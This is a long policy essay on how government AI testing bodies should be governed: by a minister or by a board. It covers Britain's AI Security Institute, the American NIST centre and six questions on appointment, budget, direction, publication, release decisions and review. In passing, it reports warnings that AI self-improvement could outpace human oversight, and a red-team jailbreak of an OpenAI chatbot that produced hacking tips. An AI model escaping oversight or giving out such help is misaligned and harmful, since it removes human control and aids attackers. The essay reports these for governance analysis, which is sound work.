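# Who government AI safety institutes and frontier-model regulators should answer to: a minister or a board

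## What it means for an AI body to answer to a minister or to a board

An AI safety institute is a public body that tests advanced AI systems and tells a government what risks it has found. Britain announced the first in November 2023. The United States, Japan and France set up their own during 2024, while the European Union and Singapore gave the work to institutions they already had. These bodies concentrate on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Their main tool is evaluation, which means testing what a model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold.

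Governments at first only tested AI models, but some have since sought a say in whether and when developers may release them. This makes an old question in public administration more important, because a body whose findings can embarrass a company or a government, and whose decisions can hold back a product, will come under pressure from both. Should it answer to one minister or to a board of appointed members, and which parts of its work should politicians stay out of?

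### Testing a model and deciding on its release

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave the institute three functions: evaluating advanced systems, doing basic safety research, and passing information between government, companies, researchers and other countries. The evaluations were to cover how much a model could help criminals and weapons makers, how it could harm society, how strong its safeguards are, and whether humans could lose control of it. The paper also says that the institute "is not a regulator" and "will not hold responsibility for any release decisions". The institute does not pass or fail models, and it does not aim to certify any system as safe, since testing may miss what a model can do.

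A regulator, by contrast, has legal power over firms. It can typically demand information, impose conditions and punish breaches. In 2024 the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, compared six institutes in *The global AI safety institute network, explained* and found that only the EU's AI Office had regulatory powers. It also warned that acting as both institute and regulator might make trust harder to build, because the Office may have to penalise the companies that share information with it.

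A release decision is a decision by a developer or public authority to allow, delay, restrict or withdraw a model. Suppose testers find that a new model can break into a certain kind of computer network, a job that would take a skilled person two days. This is a factual finding, which another team with the same access could disprove by repeating the test. Whoever decides whether to release the model must also consider that defenders could use the same skill to find holes in their own networks, that a rival may already sell something similar, and that the developer could restrict the model to vetted customers. The test result does not determine how much weight to give each consideration, so the decision-maker has to judge that.

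The line between measuring risk and deciding how much to accept is not entirely clear, because somebody has to choose which dangers to test for, how hard to push the model, and what score should cause alarm. A minister can shape what the public learns without altering any result, by dropping a whole category of tests. The distinction still matters for political control, because a politician has no standing to alter a measurement but has a fair claim to a say in how much risk a country should accept.

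That claim has some authority behind it. *The Governance of Regulatory Agencies* (Warren, 2015), a study of Ontario's energy regulator, takes its standards from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, and one of those standards is that policy belongs to elected governments. But Warren adds that an agency applying a rule to a particular party sometimes acts rather like a court, and needs a measure of independence to do so. A release decision seems to be both a policy choice and a court-like ruling. It expresses a country's tolerance for risk, and it also rules on one company's product, which that company's competitors might be glad to see delayed.

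### Who leads a body, and whom it answers to

The phrase "answer to a board" conflates the question of whether one person or several lead the body with the question of who outside it can appoint, instruct, fund, question or overrule its leaders. *Structuring Regulators* (Carrigan and Poole, 2015) treats the relation between a regulator and its political overseers as a separate dimension of design, called vertical structure.

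Replacing a single regulator with a board doesn't necessarily stop a minister from choosing who leads. In Britain, the Utilities Act 2000 replaced the individual gas and electricity regulators with an authority of at least three members, but the Secretary of State still appoints them, as the notes to the act explain under *Regulatory institutions and procedures*. Conversely, a single commissioner who can be dismissed only for proven misconduct may be freer of politicians than a five-member commission that serves at a president's pleasure.

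An AI body's legal form also affects how easily a government can change or close it. A departmental unit is a team inside a ministry, with no separate legal existence, whose staff work for the minister. An act of the legislature creates a statutory body and sets its duties and powers. A minister can usually rename, redirect or close a unit by announcement, but the government normally has to go back to the legislature to abolish a statutory body.

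The OECD's *The Governance of Regulators*, the standard guide to how the leadership of independent regulators should be structured, describes three models. Under a governing board, appointed members are legally responsible for the body and oversee a chief executive, who takes most of the day-to-day regulatory decisions with the staff. In a commission, the appointed members take the regulatory decisions themselves, usually by vote. In the single-member model, the law gives all of the body's powers to one office-holder, such as a commissioner or director. An advisory board fits none of these models because it has no power to decide. Appointing well-known people to an advisory board can make a departmental unit look more independent than it is.

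The OECD's reasons for choosing one arrangement over another come down to whether the regulator will work effectively, keep the integrity of its decisions and achieve what its mandate requires. These aims can pull apart. Smith (1997), in *Utility Regulators*, a World Bank note written mainly for developing countries, compared a lone regulator with a commission on eight characteristics and gave four to each:

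| Stronger with one person | Stronger with a commission |
|---|---|
| Speed of decisions | Resistance to improper influence |
| Accountability for decisions | Resistance to one person's preoccupations |
| Low demand on resources | Room for several perspectives |
| Predictability | Staggered terms, which loosen ties to any one government |

Smith's table is based on experienced judgement rather than measurement, and he thought the right choice often depended on a country's traditions. The Body of Knowledge on Infrastructure Regulation's *Principles for the Governance of Regulators* favours having several members, on the ground that this supports better decisions.

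If an AI body answers to a board, the board must still answer to somebody. Warren identifies three outside sources of control over an agency (the legislature, the government and the courts) and finds each limited. Legislatures delegate to agencies because they lack time and expertise. Governments have to hold back when an agency is judging a case. Courts have given agencies wide freedom to find facts and even to interpret their own statutes. The useful comparison is therefore between a body that a minister can command directly and one separated from the minister by appointed members, over whom the minister, the legislature and the courts each keep some power.

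### Independence in law and independence in practice

The usual compromise is operational independence, in which politicians set a body's aims and the body makes individual decisions without instruction. For example, the UK government sets the inflation target and the Bank of England sets the interest rate. Whether such an arrangement holds depends largely on two legal rules. The first is a power of direction, which lets a minister or president instruct the body, either in general or in a particular case. Operational independence would allow a general direction to give priority to cyber risk, but not an order to clear one company's model by Friday. The second is removal protection, which allows an appointee to be dismissed only for stated causes, such as misconduct.

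Rules of this kind describe independence in law. Independence in practice means that the people in the body actually make decisions free from undue influence, which is harder to observe. The OECD's *Being an Independent Regulator* (2016) surveyed 48 regulators in 26 countries and found that pressure enters through appointments, budgets, staffing and the conduct of consultations with government and industry. It concluded that formal safeguards work only when they shape the daily habits of leaders and staff, which it called a "culture of independence".

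A regulator with independent status may still depend every year on the goodwill of the government that chose its head. In OECD member countries, 87 percent of energy regulators and 76 percent of water regulators have independent status, though only about half of air transport regulators do, according to The Regulatory Review's *Building Independent and Accountable Regulators* (2022). Yet 88 percent of the regulators in the OECD's 2016 survey received their money one year at a time. The executive appointed the head in most cases, and parliament did so in only 15 percent. More recently, the OECD's *Governance of sector regulators* found that an independent panel helped nominate the leaders of 46 percent of regulators. These figures come from different samples, so they cannot be combined.

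A departmental unit formally answers to its minister but may have great freedom in practice because the minister admires it and leaves it alone. The next minister has no duty to continue that freedom.

### The case for a minister

The democratic argument for ministers is that voters should be able to hold an elected person responsible if a government lets a dangerous model through or holds back a useful one for no good reason. A minister has to explain the decision in the legislature and may lose office over it. Smith's table lists clearer accountability as an advantage of a lone regulator, but that advantage comes from having a single leader, who could also be an unelected commissioner. The claim for ministers is stronger, and it can be tested by checking whether a named politician defended a disputed decision in public and faced consequences if it proved wrong.

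Ministers also have access to secrets and to cabinet. The UK government argued that only governments can run evaluations that touch national security, because such tests need very sensitive knowledge. This is a good reason to make the tester a public body, but a weaker one to put it under a minister's control, since members of a statutory commission can also hold security clearances. The case for ministerial control would be stronger if intelligence agencies shared less with bodies led by boards than with units inside a ministry. Access to cabinet also lets a minister raise a danger with defence and health colleagues the same day they hear of it.

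A powerful political backer can find money quickly. The Centre for Future Generations attributed the British institute's early pace to strong support from the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and contrasted its £100 million with the $10 million that its American counterpart received for 2024/25. But both institutes sat under government departments, so the comparison is better evidence of what a powerful backer can do than of the merits of ministerial control. The fair test of ministerial control is what happens to the budget after the backer leaves office.

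Speed is probably the argument for answering to a minister that best fits frontier AI. Developers release models often, and a warning that arrives a month after release has lost much of its value. A board that meets every few weeks may have to hold important decisions for the next meeting. Counting the days between a finding and a decision would show whether a ministerial body is faster.

The Body of Knowledge on Infrastructure Regulation favours independent regulators by default but accepts one inside a ministry as a temporary arrangement where expertise is lacking. Few governments had people who could test a frontier model when they began, so a unit in a ministry may have been a sensible start. But the arrangement may be hard to end. Stix (2021) argues in *Foundations for the future*, a paper on building institutions for AI governance, that institutions are hard to change once they exist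 and that early choices constrain what governments can do later.

Answering to a minister, however, risks political interference. A minister might suppress an evaluation that embarrasses a favoured company, or rush one model's review while delaying another's. Even without an order, staff who know that a finding will be unwelcome may soften its wording, and an outsider would find this very hard to prove.

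### The case for a board

Supporters of boards first point to continuity, because an incoming government cannot replace all of a board's members at once if they serve staggered terms. Witnesses to the inquiry behind the House of Lords' *Who Watches the Watchers* valued independent regulation because it reduces political volatility and lets regulators plan beyond the next election. If they are right, testing programmes under boards should keep their staff, scope and publications largely intact through a change of government, while programmes under ministers should change course more often.

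A commission that votes can also record dissent. If two of its five members think a model's safeguards are too weak, they can publish a minority opinion, and the public learns that the question was close. Advisers to a minister usually disagree in private. This advantage exists only where members do publish their disagreements, so an assessment of a commission should check whether they have, and whether anybody later acted on the dissents.

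A board can bring together members with different expertise, a benefit it would lose if all of them were machine learning researchers. Smith advised against requiring members to have technical experience of the regulated industry, because staff and consultants can supply it, and because each expert may in effect become the sole regulator of his own field. On that view, an AI board needs people who can weigh evidence from security, law, public health and economics, and it can leave most of the machine learning to its staff.

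Separation from industry promotion may matter most. The ministry that houses an AI institute is often also responsible for attracting AI investment. Warren cites the OECD's principle that one of a regulator's functions should not compromise, or appear to compromise, its ability to perform another. A board with safety as its only duty would satisfy this principle, but one also required by statute to support growth would have the same conflict as the ministry. The wording of a board's duties therefore matters as much as the number of its members.

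A board makes it harder to hold any one person responsible for a decision. When five members vote, each can blame the other four, and the minister can tell voters that the government did not make the decision. Some politicians may like boards for exactly that reason. According to the OECD, more independent regulators also tend to face more accountability measures, which partly answers this concern. But that finding is only a count of measures, and a regulator can publish a report every year without anyone facing consequences for a bad decision.

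Any regulator risks capture by industry, which means coming to serve the firms it oversees. The risk is likely to be acute in frontier AI, because many of the people who understand the models have worked for the companies that build them. Smith argues that giving board seats to all the interested parties would make things worse. Such boards grow large and bargain in private, and if the sides are evenly balanced and a government representative holds the casting vote, short-term politics will dominate.

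Whether a board resists capture better than a single leader may depend on the industry. *Collegiality and efficiency in bureaucracy* bases its argument on whether the regulated firms have opposing interests. If they do, each firm supplies facts that the others would rather hide, and a board with diverse views can weigh them. If their interests align, the firms tend to supply information that leans the same way, and an assertive single decision-maker may be better at finding the rest. Frontier developers compete fiercely for customers, but their interests could easily coincide on how much testing the state should require. That would favour a single leader, though the leader could be a protected commissioner instead of a minister.

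Vacant seats are a more ordinary weakness. A commission without enough members for a valid vote may be unable to act, and a government that dislikes it can leave seats empty. *Submerged Independent Agencies* describes American agencies that civil servants keep running while the top posts are empty. Even a full commission may not make the decisions that the law assigns to it. In one dispute the paper recounts, commissioners asked their chair to put a staff decision to a vote of the full commission, but the vote never took place.

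### Six questions to ask of any such body

A body's name rarely shows who controls it. The same six questions apply to a unit in a British ministry, a European office or a Japanese commission. Each question needs separate answers for evaluation and for release, because a government could sensibly leave testing to a board and keep the release decision for a minister.

1. Who appoints the leaders, and who can remove them? Fixed terms mean little if the appointing politician can dismiss at will, and a leader who hopes for reappointment may be cautious even with strong protection.
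2. Who sets the budget, and for how long? A fund that lasts five years gives a body more room to offend than a yearly grant. A levy on developers would reduce its dependence on the treasury, but ministers or legislators may still control the rate.
3. Who can direct the work? This covers instructions about a single model as well as general priorities, including the power to stop a line of testing.
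4. Who controls publication? A tester with complete scientific freedom has little influence if a minister decides which findings leave the building. Security may justify withholding details, and then it matters who judges what is secret.
5. Who takes the release decision? It may be the developer, the testing body, a minister or a head of government. Where the law is silent, an informal request from a powerful office can have nearly the same effect as an order.
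6. Who can review the decision afterwards? Smith found that appeals usually cover errors of fact or law, including a failure to follow the required process, and that the reviewing body generally may not substitute its own view of the merits. For a frontier model the speed of review matters as well, since a developer who wins in court after a year may by then have a model that nobody wants.

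## Britain's AI Security Institute: a unit inside government

Britain's AI Security Institute has been a team inside a ministry since November 2023, and no act of Parliament created it. It has worked under three prime ministers and two governing parties. Politicians have renamed it, narrowed its scope and moved it to another department without needing a vote in Parliament. The institute shows both what an AI tester can gain from working close to ministers and how much it depends on them.

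### From a taskforce to an institute

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute to a 2023 meeting at No 10 Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. By Sunak's account, the company heads admitted that the speed of progress had surprised even them. The same year his government set up the Frontier AI Taskforce, a research team linked to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). After four months building the team, the government turned it into the AI Safety Institute on 2 November, according to its announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*.

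The taskforce had also looked for uses of AI in public services and worked to strengthen the country's AI capabilities. Those jobs stayed with policy officials in DSIT, and the institute took only the research and testing. This separated the testing of AI from its promotion, but the same Secretary of State remained responsible for both.

The institute's founding document, which the Secretary of State presented to Parliament, was a policy paper and not a law. In it, the UK government wrote that the institute was not a regulator, would "not determine government regulation", and would only supply evidence to those who did. The institute's access to models depended on pledges that the companies had made to the prime minister. The government promised evaluations "independent of commercial pressures" but made no similar promise about pressure from ministers. It also said that the institute would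 share its findings "appropriately", but did not say who would decide what was appropriate.

That emphasis made sense in 2023, when companies did most of the testing of their own models and outsiders could not verify the results. "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework," Sunak said in The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, the original of The Star's article. But the emphasis meant that only habit and goodwill protected the institute's independence from government.

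The institute's funding has been more stable than its legal form might suggest. The founding paper promised to maintain the taskforce's 2024–25 funding each year until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money. Sunak lost office in July 2024, and the Labour governments that followed kept funding it. The AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing capacity. Mint's *AI oversight* adds that the government gave it £240 million in 2025. But both main parties wanted the institute, so its budget has not yet been tested by a government that doubted its value.

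### A chair without a governing board

Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, chaired the taskforce and stayed on as chair of the institute. The taskforce's External Advisory Board, made up of experts in fields from national security to computer science, moved to the institute with him. The founding paper gave the board an advisory role, not a governing one, and gave the chair no stated power over staff, money or findings.

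A chair and advisers of this kind can still warn a minister privately, give a young organisation credibility and resign in public if they think someone has suppressed a result, but they cannot outvote a minister or refuse an instruction on the institute's behalf. The institute's current list of leaders includes a director, two research directors, a chief strategy officer, a chair and a vice-chair, but no board.

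Senior staff have also moved between the institute and Downing Street. The director, Henry de Zoete, was once the prime minister's AI adviser. In August 2025 the government gave that post to Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, who had led OpenAI's governance team. According to the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025), she would report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, and split her time between No 10 and the institute.

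Her roles changed again in September 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that she would give up both full-time posts for personal reasons. She became vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the government's new AI Taskforce, and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. The founding paper had not provided for a vice-chair, and the announcement described her new work as strategic advice.

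The AI Taskforce she advises, a different body from the 2023 taskforce, runs the government's overall AI strategy, including the use of AI for economic growth. A scientist who works in both places can make sure ministers hear about a dangerous result and can explain what it means, but she also has to work with people whose plans that result may upset. Nobody has shown that holding both posts has changed a finding, but a statutory body with a safety duty would probably have rules on whether one person could do so.

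### What ministers changed without a vote

"I am renaming our AI Safety Institute as the AI Security Institute," Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said on 14 February 2025, according to *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*. He said its staff were scientists and "not politicians – nor should they be", but in the same speech he also said which subjects they were and were not studying.

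Ten days later Kyle (2025) explained the change in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science and technology committee. The institute would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not focus on bias or freedom of speech. He had "instructed the Institute" to take a leading role in testing models from anywhere, open or closed. He had also launched a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office.

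The institute's founding paper listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the harms that early evaluations would probably cover. Yet in DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change". Both statements can be true if the institute had done little work on bias by then, in which case Kyle ruled out future testing for bias without changing existing programmes. The institute still researches how AI influences people and affects society more widely.

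All of this was general direction, in the terms of operational independence. Kyle set priorities, as a minister may reasonably do, and is not reported to have given any order about a particular company's result. But no statute stopped him from going further. The notice announcing the renaming also announced an agreement with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, on using AI to help the economy grow. The department was seeking economic benefits from a company whose models its staff tested.

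A larger change came in July 2026, when Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister and broke up DSIT, dividing its functions among several departments. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* assigned AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and the AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office, the ministry that supports the prime minister. It placed the new AI Taskforce in an Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, alongside No 10.

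A statutory body that lost its parent department would normally get a new sponsoring minister and keep the same legal duties. The AI Security Institute had no such duties. Its page on the government website now places it in the Cabinet Office, while its own home page in October still described it as a directorate of DSIT. The staff, director and testing seem to have carried on, so abolishing the department did less damage than it could have, given the institute's weak legal position.

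The move took the institute out of the science and technology department and brought it closer to the prime minister. Testing and promotion remain together, because the Cabinet Office is also responsible for spreading AI through the civil service. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, holds posts in both the Cabinet Office and the business department.

### The letter of November 2026

On 29 November 2026 the institute's two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham about the growing risks of AI. He was due to appear the next day before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. They made their advice public on 30 November in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) states that they did so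 at his request.

The directors warned about AI companies' growing use of AI to build the next generation of models. They wrote that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them. They found "no reliable evidence" that today's safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. They added that signs of self-improvement might appear only once the process had begun, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, which cites Politico.

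Burnham read the central conclusion to the committee, including its uncertainty. He then went further in his own words, telling the MPs that AI had reached a "tipping point" beyond which it could do serious damage, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and plans for an international agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. He also tasked the institute with publishing details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting and offering its expertise to other countries.

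Defenders of the present arrangement see this as close to ideal. Scientists gave the head of government an uncomfortable warning on a Sunday, and by Monday he had put it before Parliament and promised to act on it. He didn't hide their doubts to simplify the message. A body that needed its board's approval to send such a letter might have missed the hearing.

But the speed came mainly from the directors' access to the prime minister, and access doesn't require him to control them. The head of a statutory body can also write to Downing Street. Closeness to power hadn't made AI a priority for Burnham earlier, either. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the Financial Times as saying that AI had seemed largely peripheral for him when he took office in July. It also cites Tom Ough of UnHerd, who thought it took both the letter and a cyber-attack on the Department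 for Work and Pensions to move him. The attack had happened only the week before, so nobody can say how much the letter achieved by itself.

A more worrying reading is possible because the prime minister asked for the letter to be published. Officials' advice to ministers normally stays private. This letter suited Burnham, who was about to make AI safety the theme of his G20 presidency, and he released it on the afternoon when it was most useful to him. If the directors had written instead that the government's failure to legislate was leaving dangerous models untested, he could have chosen not to publish it.

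No 10's announcement combined what Burnham had heard from the institute with what he had heard from the heads of AI companies, who have commercial interests in how governments see the risk. The published letter lets readers separate the testers' judgement from the companies' views and the prime minister's rhetoric.

The institute also publishes much of its technical research without a political occasion of this kind or a request from ministers. In April 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but withheld it from the public because of its hacking ability, and the institute released its findings six days later. The letter, by contrast, is a judgement addressed to a politician about what the evidence means. Although the letter expressed alarm, it did not embarrass the government, and a published judgement that did so would be a better test of independence.

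MPs had more trouble getting access to the institute than the prime minister did. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to de Zoete on 7 September, copying in Narayan, that the Commons committee he chaired had asked for a meeting in July and waited almost two months for a reply. The institute then offered a date when Parliament was not sitting. The reorganisation of government that summer may explain some of the delay. The institute gave evidence alongside senior officials on 13 October, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). But the difference in access is a reminder that the institute answers mainly to ministers.

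### What became of the promised law

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised "binding regulation" on the few companies developing the most powerful models. *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* (Jackson, 2025) reports that Kyle said in November 2024 that he would legislate within a year. The law was meant to turn companies' voluntary promises to submit models for testing into legal obligations. The government also pledged to make the institute a statutory body at arm's length from ministers, which would have given it duties that a reshuffle could not remove.

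By March 2025 the bill was late, and Onwurah was asking whether American criticism of European regulation had caused the delay. Anonymous Labour sources had told The Guardian that ministers were holding it back to please the Trump administration. In December, *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (LabourList, 2025) noted that the government had still not introduced a bill, and attributed this to competing priorities.

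Ministers have since treated a law as one option among several. In August 2026, according to ITPro's *Reports*, Narayan said he would consider compulsory testing before release if it proved necessary, but warned against "obsessing only with the mechanism". On 23 September Narayan (2026) told the committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that he declined at Labour's conference to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. A lawyer whom Breese cites thought this overstated, since a developer who copies protected work risks a civil lawsuit rather than a ban on training.

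At the end of November 2026, the government had no bill before Parliament to regulate frontier models or give the institute a statutory basis. Its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill covers essential services, data centres and technology suppliers, but does not change the institute's status. The government has therefore not yet fulfilled its 2024 pledge. The institute has changed its name and its department since then, but it is still a departmental unit.

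One of Burnham's four principles for the G20 is that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risk. This makes the gap in Britain more awkward, because the government's own experts have no legal right to do so.

### Rival plans for a statutory body

Several British proposals would change this, but they differ on which body should receive legal powers. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, wants testing to be part of a regulatory system that can compel access to models and block unsafe releases, so that a tester's finding leads to a decision that a company must obey. A speaker in a House of Lords debate quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute's description of the government's approach as "increasingly out of step with public attitudes", according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026).

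A private member's bill from Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, addresses a different gap. The bill, which the government has not adopted, would require the Secretary of State to create an AI Authority, mainly to coordinate existing regulators, look for subjects that none of them covers and accredit independent auditors. The Authority could be useful without ever testing a frontier model. But the minister would set it up through regulations, so its independence would depend heavily on how the minister wrote them.

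In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. Human rights cover far more than catastrophic risk, including the discrimination that Kyle removed from the institute's focus. A regulator with that remit would need to examine ordinary uses of AI in hiring or policing as well as a new model's hacking capabilities. That breadth would suit a board with members from different fields, but it could also make frontier testing a lower priority.

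The most detailed plan comes from Byrne's committee, in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November. The committee identified ten gaps in British safeguards, among them the lack of statutory access to models and of any power to stop a dangerous release. It asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* sets out how the committee would divide the work:

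- Ministers, who answer to Parliament, would decide which risks society should accept.
- The institute would supply the technical evidence.
- A new statutory regulator, separate from the institute, would enforce the rules. It could demand independent checks of safety claims, pause risky training, delay or prohibit a release and suspend a service.

The committee's plan separates measuring a risk from deciding how much of it to accept. It gives politicians the choice that voters can hold them responsible for and keeps them out of individual rulings. It also addresses the Centre for Future Generations' warning that companies may lose trust in a tester that can punish them. The LabourList contributor would instead make the institute the regulator, arguing that it already has the expertise. That would be quicker to set up, but it would create the conflict that the committee's plan tries to avoid.

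The committee's plan is weak because it improves the regulator's independence more than the institute's. If the institute remained a unit in the Cabinet Office, ministers could still influence the evidence by choosing what it tests, and so indirectly influence a regulator that relied on that evidence. The plan would be stronger if the new law also protected the institute's choice of tests and its right to publish.

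### Would a statute cost speed, recruits and cooperation?

Defenders of the present arrangement reply that a statute could damage what makes the institute work. The institute describes itself as "like a startup in the government". It can take on a new risk without waiting for Parliament to amend its duties, which is how Kyle created the criminal misuse team. A statute written in 2023 that listed the dangers to test for might have been out of date by 2026. This is a good argument against a detailed list, but a short act could set a broad purpose and leave the choice of tests to the scientists.

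Recruitment is a serious concern, because the institute competes with companies that pay far more. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with drawing leading technical people into government despite lower salaries. Some of them might not want to work for a regulator, where lawyers would have to review each finding before the institute used it against a company. Making the institute statutory without giving it regulatory powers is less of a threat, because an act could leave the research culture untouched and even allow more freedom over pay than civil service rules do.

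The argument from voluntary cooperation is the hardest to dismiss. Companies now give the institute early access to models, share some of their development methods, and fix weaknesses it reports. The New York Times reports that a team broke through the safeguards of a new OpenAI chatbot in about six hours and obtained hacking tips. The team's leader said that developers who receive such results try to fix the problem and report back. A company that feared a fine might show the testers only what the law required. Separating the institute from the regulator would reduce that fear but not remove it, since the company would know that the regulator might still get the evidence.

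Relying on developers' goodwill has also failed several times. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that in 2024 a committee of MPs found the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release, despite the developers' promises. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'* quotes the Cabinet Office's reply that the institute was still working closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. Later that month, the institute lost early access for 17 days after a reported White House request to withhold new models.

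A British statute might not have prevented that last interruption. American companies would have had to choose between obeying British law and following their own government's wishes, and Britain's main sanction would have been to keep their products out of its market. Legal powers would help most when a company itself preferred not to cooperate. They would also strengthen the institute's bargaining position, which would then depend less on the goodwill of each new chief executive.

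The reply is therefore a better argument against turning the institute into a regulator than against giving it a statutory basis. An act that guaranteed its purpose, access and freedom to publish, but left enforcement to another body, would pose little risk to its speed or recruitment. The effect on companies' openness is harder to predict, and the government has published no trial or comparison that would settle the question.

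### The six questions

Ministers have wide control over the AI Security Institute's evaluations and have used that control mainly to set general priorities. Neither they nor any other British authority has a specific legal power over the release of a frontier model.

| Question | Evaluation | Release decision |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes? | The government. The founding paper gives the leaders no fixed terms or removal protection. | Developers choose the executives who decide. |
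| Who sets the budget? | Ministers and the Treasury, who have promised yearly funding to the end of the decade but can withdraw it. | The state has no separate budget for release decisions, because it makes none. |
| Who can direct the work? | Ministers. Kyle changed the institute's scope and told it which models to test. | Ministers can ask a developer to wait but have no specific power to order it. |
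| Who controls publication? | The institute publishes research, but no statute protects its right to do so. Burnham asked for the letter of November 2026 to appear. | Developers decide what to disclose about their reasons. |
| Who decides? | The institute's scientists reach the findings, within priorities that ministers can set. | The developer, with or without the institute's advice. |
| Who can review? | MPs can question ministers and staff, and other testers can repeat the work if a company gives them access. | No regulator can overturn a developer's choice before release, and courts would mostly become involved after harm. |

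## The American testing centre: a unit under the Commerce Secretary and the White House

In the United States, a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests frontier models for the government. NIST is the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. Like Britain's institute, the unit has no statute of its own, but it has much less money. It lost two directors between April and July 2026, while White House officials reportedly became more involved in running it.

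The Commerce Secretary is the nearest American equivalent of a British minister, but sits in the president's cabinet and not in Congress, and serves only as long as the president wishes. Committees of Congress can question the Secretary, but voters who object to the Secretary's decisions can only vote against the president.

### Two renamings

President Joe Biden's administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the same month as Britain's. Leading companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

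On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Donald Trump's Commerce Secretary, announced that he would turn the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) says he acted "under the direction of President Trump". MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* quotes his complaint about "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security", and his promise that such standards would no longer limit innovators.

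The renamed centre would now concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). It would also look for foreign influence spread through rival countries' AI systems. Peter Kyle had narrowed the British institute's scope in a similar direction four months earlier, also without a vote. Lutnick went further by making the centre industry's main point of contact with the government on testing, so the companies whose models it examines are also something like its clients.

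The second renaming followed the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an order that Trump signed on 29 September. The order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout the executive branch, as far as the law permits, according to Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI*. By the next afternoon the new term was on NIST's nine-year-old web page *Super intelligence* (2017). The testing unit's official page is now NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It describes the centre's purpose in almost the same words that NIST used in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI", so only the name seems to have changed this time.

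### A small unit inside a statutory agency

Congress created NIST by statute but has passed no act establishing the centre. When Lutnick announced the first renaming, NIST (2025) told its outside advisory committee that the centre would "continue to operate within NIST". The centre's director reports to the director of NIST, who reports to the Secretary. The Associated Press calls the centre an independent division of the Commerce Department, but that independence can only be a matter of custom.

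The centre's place within NIST still has some value. NIST has a long reputation for careful measurement and does not generally regulate companies, which suits a body that depends on voluntary agreements. According to the Financial Express, the centre works with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI, and examines some of their models before release. According to NIST, it has also agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, evaluate AI before the government uses it.

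The centre receives about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of the British institute's budget. The agency repeated that comparison at the end of November in a report carried by WSOC-TV. The allocation has not grown since 2024/25, although the models have become far more capable. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A developer may well want a stronger government tester, since a clean result from a respected laboratory reassures customers and costs less than a licensing system.

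### Two directors in one spring and summer

Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked for Anthropic, became the centre's director in April 2026 and lost the job within days. The Associated Press says he was fired but, according to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that he was asked to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Neither MeriTalk nor the Associated Press cites a public statement confirming this reason.

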